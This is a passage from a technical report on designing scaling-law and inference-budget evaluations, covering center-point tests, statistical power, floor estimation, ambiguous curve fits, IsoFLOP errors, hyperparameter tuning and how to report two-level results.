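A small-scale ranking is therefore a reasonable way to discard clearly worse datasets or model designs before a run with 50 to 100 times the compute, provided the settings are well tuned. It is much riskier for choices that trade early speed for later gains, such as filter strictness, batch size and the length of the model's answers. The evidence also doesn't cover the largest models. A training run of $10^{25}$ FLOP uses about 14,000 times as much compute as the largest runs in *DataDecide*, and a lead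 that narrows slowly over a 50-fold increase could easily disappear over one that large.

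## What a third and further levels add, and what they cost

A tester who suspects that a scaling curve bends between two levels can run a third test between them. In the invented example, the model scores 40% at 1 million tokens and 60% at 10 million, so a straight line on a logarithmic axis passes through 50% at about 3.16 million. If the model's true score there is well above or below 50%, the straight line does not describe how performance changes between the two levels.

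### The center-point test

Engineers call this a center-point test. It comes from response-surface methodology, a set of techniques for finding the best settings of a process, which George Box and K. B. Wilson introduced in 1951 for chemical experiments. They started with two-level experiments, which need fewer runs, and added levels near the optimum, where curvature matters most.

When an experiment has many inputs, adding a center point takes far fewer combinations than adding a third level to every input. Five inputs at two levels each give 32 combinations, and at three levels each they give 243. Adding one combination with every input at its middle value brings the 32 only to 33. But this tests only the combined curvature of all five inputs, so an upward bend in one input and a downward bend in another can cancel. If the test does detect a bend, you can't tell from a single center point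 which input is responsible.

With a single input, the tester subtracts the average of the two end results from the middle result. Call this difference the bend. Suppose the tester has $n$ runs, puts a share $w$ of them in the middle, and splits the rest equally between the ends. If one run has variance $s^2$, the middle average has variance $s^2/(wn)$. The average of the two ends uses the other $(1-w)n$ runs, so its variance is $s^2/((1-w)n)$. The variance of the bend is the sum:

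$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{bend}) = \frac{s^2}{n}\left[\frac{1}{w} + \frac{1}{1-w}\right]$$

This is smallest when half the runs are in the middle. But those runs add nothing to the slope estimate, whose variance grows as $1/(1-w)$.

| Share of runs in the middle | Variance of the bend, relative to the best design | Variance of the slope, relative to two ends |
|---|---|---|
| None | No estimate | 1 |
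| 10% | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| 20% | 1.6 | 1.25 |
| One third | 1.125 | 1.5 |
| Half | 1 | 2 |

An even split of runs over three levels gives an estimate of the bend whose variance is only 12.5% higher than under the best design. A tester who mainly wants the slope can put a fifth of the runs at the middle level and still roughly check whether the relationship is a straight line.

### Detecting a bend takes many tasks

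Suppose the tester tries 100 independent tasks at each of three levels, with pass rates near 50%. The standard error is then 5 points for each score, 3.5 for the average of the two end scores, and 6.1 for the bend. If the true bend is 5 points, about the size a 62% ceiling would produce in the invented pair, this test has only a 13% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level.

Statisticians call that chance the *power* of the test and often aim for 80%, which requires the true bend to be 2.8 times its standard error. For a bend of 5 points, the standard error has to be about 1.8 points, which takes about 1,200 tasks per level, or 3,600 attempts in all.

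| True bend | Tasks per level for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 10 points | 300 |
| 5 points | 1,200 |
| 2 points | 7,400 |
| 1 point | 29,000 |

By comparison, about 100 tasks at each end are enough to detect the 20-point gain itself. A typical benchmark can therefore show that a bigger budget helps, but not whether the curve is straight. AISI's five main benchmarks in its study of inference budgets had 100 tasks or fewer each. Running each of 100 tasks five times helps, but the 500 results aren't independent, because a model tends to fail a very hard task all five times.

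Using the same tasks at every level helps more. A hard task lowers all three scores, so much of its effect cancels when the tester subtracts the average of the two end scores from the middle score. If results on the same task have a correlation of $\rho$ between any two levels, the number of tasks needed is multiplied by $1-\rho$. With a correlation of 0.6, detecting a 5-point bend would take about 470 tasks instead of 1,200.

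Cumulative curves provide a middle level without extra runs. They also further reduce the number of tasks needed, because a task solved at one budget stays solved at every larger one, so only tasks first solved between 1 million and 10 million tokens help measure the bend. If the model gains 15 of its 20 points by 3.16 million tokens and the other 5 after that, the bend is 5 points, and about 150 tasks are enough to detect it.

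### In the middle or at the top?

A tester can also run the third level at 100 million tokens, above the other two rather than between them, which makes 10 million the middle of three equally spaced levels. The table shows how many separate tasks per level each design needs to reject the log-linear line with 80% power, depending on which curve is true.

| True curve | Third level at 3.16 million | Third level at 100 million |
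|---|---|---|
| Logistic with a 100% ceiling | No number is enough | 13,000 |
| Power law in the failure rate, no floor | 28,000 | 2,500 |
| Power law with a 62% ceiling | 1,000 | 340 |

The logistic curve passes through exactly 50% at 3.16 million tokens, so a test there can't distinguish it from the line. Adding a top level requires fewer tasks than adding a middle level in every case, because the wider range makes the bend larger, but each task uses more tokens. If every run uses its whole budget, one task at all three levels takes about 14 million tokens with the extra level in the middle and 111 million with it at the top. For the curve with the 62% ceiling, the middle level takes fewer tokens in total, about 14 billion compared with 38 billion for the top. For the power law without a floor, the top level takes fewer, about 270 billion compared with 400 billion for the middle.

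So the middle is the better place to look for a plateau, a peak or a dip between the two original levels. A result there also narrows the bounds that can be set without assuming a formula for the curve. If the score never falls as tokens increase, a result of 50% at 3.16 million tokens means that scores are between 40% and 50% in the lower half of the token range and between 50% and 60% in the upper half. Under the same assumption, a result of 60% would show that the curve is flat from 3.16 million to 10 million tokens.

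The third level is better placed at the top when a decision depends on larger budgets. The developer who promised extra safeguards at a score of 75% had forecasts ranging from 62% to 80% for 100 million tokens. A run at 100 million tokens would measure the score directly, whichever curve is right.

### Estimating a floor from three levels

A third level also lets a forecaster estimate a floor instead of borrowing one. If loss follows a power law with a floor $E$, equal steps on a logarithmic axis shrink the gap above the floor by a constant factor. Three equally spaced results $L_1$, $L_2$ and $L_3$ then give

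$$E = \frac{L_1 L_3 - L_2^2}{L_1 + L_3 - 2L_2}$$

DeepMind's Chinchilla formula gives losses of 3.00, 2.34 and 2.01 at $10^{19}$, $10^{21}$ and $10^{23}$ FLOP. Putting these into the equation gives a floor of 1.68, close to the formula's 1.69, and a forecast of 1.85 at $10^{25}$ FLOP, which matches the formula's. A forecaster who used only the first two levels and assumed no floor would predict 1.42 at $10^{25}$ FLOP.

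The denominator is twice the bend (with the sign reversed), so the estimate is unreliable when the bend is small compared with the error in the results. Suppose the middle loss is 1% too high or too low and the other two are exact:

| Training compute at the three levels (FLOP) | Estimated floor | Forecast at $10^{25}$ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{19}$, $10^{20}$, $10^{21}$ | 0.9 to 2.0 | 1.6 to 2.0 |
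| $10^{19}$, $10^{21}$, $10^{23}$ | 1.57 to 1.76 | 1.81 to 1.87 |

Adding a level at the top gives a much better forecast than adding one in the middle, but the run at $10^{23}$ FLOP uses 1,000 times as much compute as the run at $10^{20}$. Even with the wider range, the estimate of the floor is less certain than the forecast one step ahead.

Three results can't test this formula, because it has three constants. A test needs a fourth level.

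### Ten levels and a 75-fold disagreement

Spare levels don't guarantee a useful forecast. In *Ambiguous Fits*, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) generated ten artificial losses at compute levels between $10^{17}$ and $10^{21}$ FLOP, with 2% random noise, and fitted a power law with a floor. They found two sets of constants with fitting errors within 1% of the lowest possible. At 300 times the largest tested compute, the two curves differed 74.6-fold in the compute needed to reach the same loss.

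The usual fitting method runs an optimizer from many starting points and keeps the best result, which doesn't show whether a better or very different fit exists. Mlodozeniec and Frei instead divide the space of possible constants into boxes and calculate a lower limit on the fitting error within each box. They discard boxes whose limit is too high and split the others until only good fits remain. They can then prove how much the forecasts of all near-best fits can differ. In the artificial example, the predicted loss at 300 times the tested range ranged from 0.12 to 0.24.

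This example was designed to be ambiguous. The true curve joined two power laws with different exponents, so the fitted formula had the wrong shape. The 74.6-fold difference therefore shows what can happen, not a typical error. But the 1% limit is strict. In ordinary least squares with ten results and three constants, a 95% confidence interval for a forecast allows fits whose squared error is up to about 80% above the minimum.

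Mlodozeniec and Frei also studied four real collections of 81 to 149 training runs, including those from Chinchilla and Meta's Llama 3. They looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard method found. At 300 times the tested range, those curves gave estimates of the compute needed for a given loss that differed by factors of 14 to 146.

These figures come from a looser test than the 74.6, because the standard fits had errors 2% to 180% above the minimum. A better optimizer would remove some of the disagreement. But the search for extreme curves could have missed some, so the range under this test may be wider. Both results are good reasons to distrust a single fitted curve at 300 times the tested compute, but they don't show how wrong such forecasts usually are.

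A large run can settle much of the disagreement. Delphi, one of the four collections, also includes seven larger models for checking forecasts. The largest of these used about 275 times as much compute as the largest of the 81 runs in the fit, and at least three times as much as all 81 combined.

### Errors that remain without noise

More levels don't correct a formula with the wrong shape, as the *IsoFLOP* method shows. DeepMind used this method for Chinchilla and Meta used it for Llama 3, to work out how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. It has three steps:

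1. At each of several compute budgets, the developer trains models of different sizes, giving the smaller models more text so that every run uses the same compute.
2. The losses at each budget form a valley when plotted against the logarithm of model size. The developer fits a parabola and takes its lowest point as the best size.
3. The developer draws a straight line through the best sizes on logarithmic axes and extends it to larger budgets.

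Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, applied the method to noise-free losses calculated from known formulas, with 15 model sizes at each of five budgets. The method was exact when the exponents for parameters and data were equal. With DeepMind's published exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, the loss curve is steeper on one side of its minimum than the other, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola misses the true minimum. The error is the same at every budget, so the final line has the right slope but the wrong height.

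When the sizes ranged from a sixteenth of the best size to 16 times it, the line's intercept was off by 4.1%, or by 8.5% for a more lopsided valley. Because the intercept is a logarithm, these errors mean recommending about 5% and 23% too few training tokens. Narrowing the sizes to between half and twice the best one cut the smaller error to 0.3%. Box and Draper advise moving runs towards the center for the same reason. The drawback in both cases is that the valley is shallow over a narrow range, so noise in the losses matters more.

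For Llama 3, Czech and colleagues read the published results off a chart and extended them to the $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP that Meta used for its largest model. The parabola method gave a recommended training token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of the full loss formula did. They estimate that using the higher count would waste 6.5% of the training compute, worth about $1.4 million, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

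The shape of the parabola explains very little of that gap, since the waste was only 0.2% in a noise-free simulation of Llama 3. The two methods nearly agreed after Czech and colleagues removed data in which most of the sizes lay on one side of the valley or the valley was too shallow to locate its bottom. The estimate also depends on the direct fit being correct. But the Llama 3 results are among those for which Mlodozeniec and Frei found widely different curves, and the forecast is for a budget about 3,800 times the largest one tested. The $1.4 million is therefore only a rough estimate of what a bad design can cost.

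### How many models to train

*A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (2024) gave the most thorough earlier advice on this. It fit more than 1,000 scaling laws to losses from 485 existing models, then checked the forecasts against larger models that had already finished training.

Models close to the target in size generally gave the best forecasts. But the loss of otherwise identical models could differ by up to about 4% because of their random starting points, and one unlucky run could badly distort a fit based on only a few models. Training several small models was therefore sometimes better than spending the same compute on one large one. Fits were also much better when they included losses from partway through each run but left out roughly the first 10% of training.

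The size gap between the model used for a forecast and the model being predicted also mattered. The guide's method of borrowing constants from other model families worked well for OLMo but badly for OPT, a family of models from Meta. Forecasts for the largest OPT model, with 175 billion parameters, were off by 37% when they came from a model with 8.7 billion, by 25% from one with 13 billion, and by 15% from one with 30 billion.

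The compute needed for each extra level of model size rises quickly. If training data grows in proportion to the model, doubling the number of parameters quadruples the compute. By this rule, Lourie and colleagues calculate that one run with 1 billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, 1,024 runs with 34 million, or 65,536 runs with 4 million. A tester can therefore do hundreds of runs at a small size. The guide's results suggest using some of them to reduce noise, though Lourie and colleagues have since found a more important use for them.

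### Too little tuning can hide the curve

Researchers had found that scaling laws fitted to models with fewer than 100 million parameters were unreliable. Lourie and colleagues argue that poor tuning is the main reason. They fitted laws to models with 4 million to 34 million parameters and checked the forecasts on models with up to 268 million. At each size they tried random combinations of training settings, such as learning rate and batch size, and used the best results.

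| Combinations tried per size | Resulting scaling law |
|---|---|
| 4 | Not visible |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate reliably |
| 64 | Visible, but forecasts are weak |
| 256 | Accurate forecasts |

Other choices had less effect on whether a law appeared. Different ways of counting parameters all produced reasonable laws. Lowering the learning rate towards the end of training cut the squared forecast error by 98%, but the law was still recognizable without it.

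Small models are harder to tune because fewer combinations of settings work well. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of the random combinations came within 0.1 bits per character (a measure of loss) of the best achievable result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A tester who tries four random combinations therefore has about a 28% chance of getting that close with the smaller model and a 73% chance with the larger one.

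Poor tuning is a serious problem for two-level comparisons because it biases results in one direction. Apart from random variation between runs, the best result a tester finds can't be better than the best achievable one, and it usually falls further short for the smaller model. Equal, light tuning at both sizes therefore tends to exaggerate the benefit of scale. Training more copies of the same poorly tuned models would make the estimated slope more precise, but it would still be exaggerated.

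Lourie and colleagues used 256 runs at each size to search seven settings over very wide ranges, including learning rates that differed by a factor of up to 10,000. A developer who starts from a recipe known to work can search a narrower range with fewer runs. Even the full search is practical at these sizes. By their ratios, 256 runs at each of the four sizes used for fitting take about a third as much compute as a single run of a model with 1 billion parameters.

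Careful tuning still doesn't make the floor reliable: even 128 runs at each of the four sizes left the floor estimates unstable.

Lourie and colleagues recommend a few widely separated sizes over many similar ones. They followed this advice when comparing pre-norm and post-norm transformers, using two sizes for fitting and one for checking. They also tested each model after different amounts of training, which gave them many levels of data. But two model sizes can't separately determine the floor, the coefficient on model size and its exponent. Fitting to all three sizes gives just enough information to determine those constants, but leaves no check on the formula. This helps explain why their long-range forecast depended on what they assumed about the floors.

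Lourie and colleagues also calculate how much an error at each size affects a forecast, assuming a straight line on two logarithmic axes. With four equally spaced sizes, the forecast for the next size up is

$$\hat{y}_5 = -\tfrac{1}{2}y_1 + 0\,y_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}y_3 + y_4$$

where $y_1$ to $y_4$ are the logarithms of the losses from the smallest size to the largest. An error at the largest size passes straight into the forecast, while an error at the second-smallest has no effect. In their worked example, the best plan spends most of the compute on the largest size and almost nothing on the second-smallest. They have not yet tried this plan in practice. It also takes the straight line for granted: a result with no weight in the forecast can still show that the line is wrong.

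### What to report from two levels

Many testers will still be able to afford only two levels. A good report of the invented pair could read:

> We tested the model on 100 independent tasks at each of two token caps. It solved 40% with a cap of 1 million tokens per task and 60% with a cap of 10 million. The average slope between these caps is 20 percentage points per tenfold increase in the cap, with a 95% margin of 14 points either way. We tested no other caps.

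Giving both levels and their ratio lets readers compare results from tests with different ranges. Giving both scores also makes clear whether a gain is in percent or percentage points, which was hard to tell from AISI's reported gains of "59%" and "25%". The report also has to specify the axis, as does any claim that a curve is linear.

The report should state what the margin of error covers. Repeated runs on the same tasks measure the model's randomness but don't show how much the result would change with other tasks. If the levels are model sizes, the margin should also reflect differences between training runs. The report should then give the number of training settings tried at each size and state whether the training data grew with the model. If the levels are token budgets, it should state how the tester graded answers at each budget and whether the tasks were the same at both.

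A tester who adds a forecast should name the assumed curve and give the range that other plausible curves predict, such as 62% to 80% at 100 million tokens for the invented pair.
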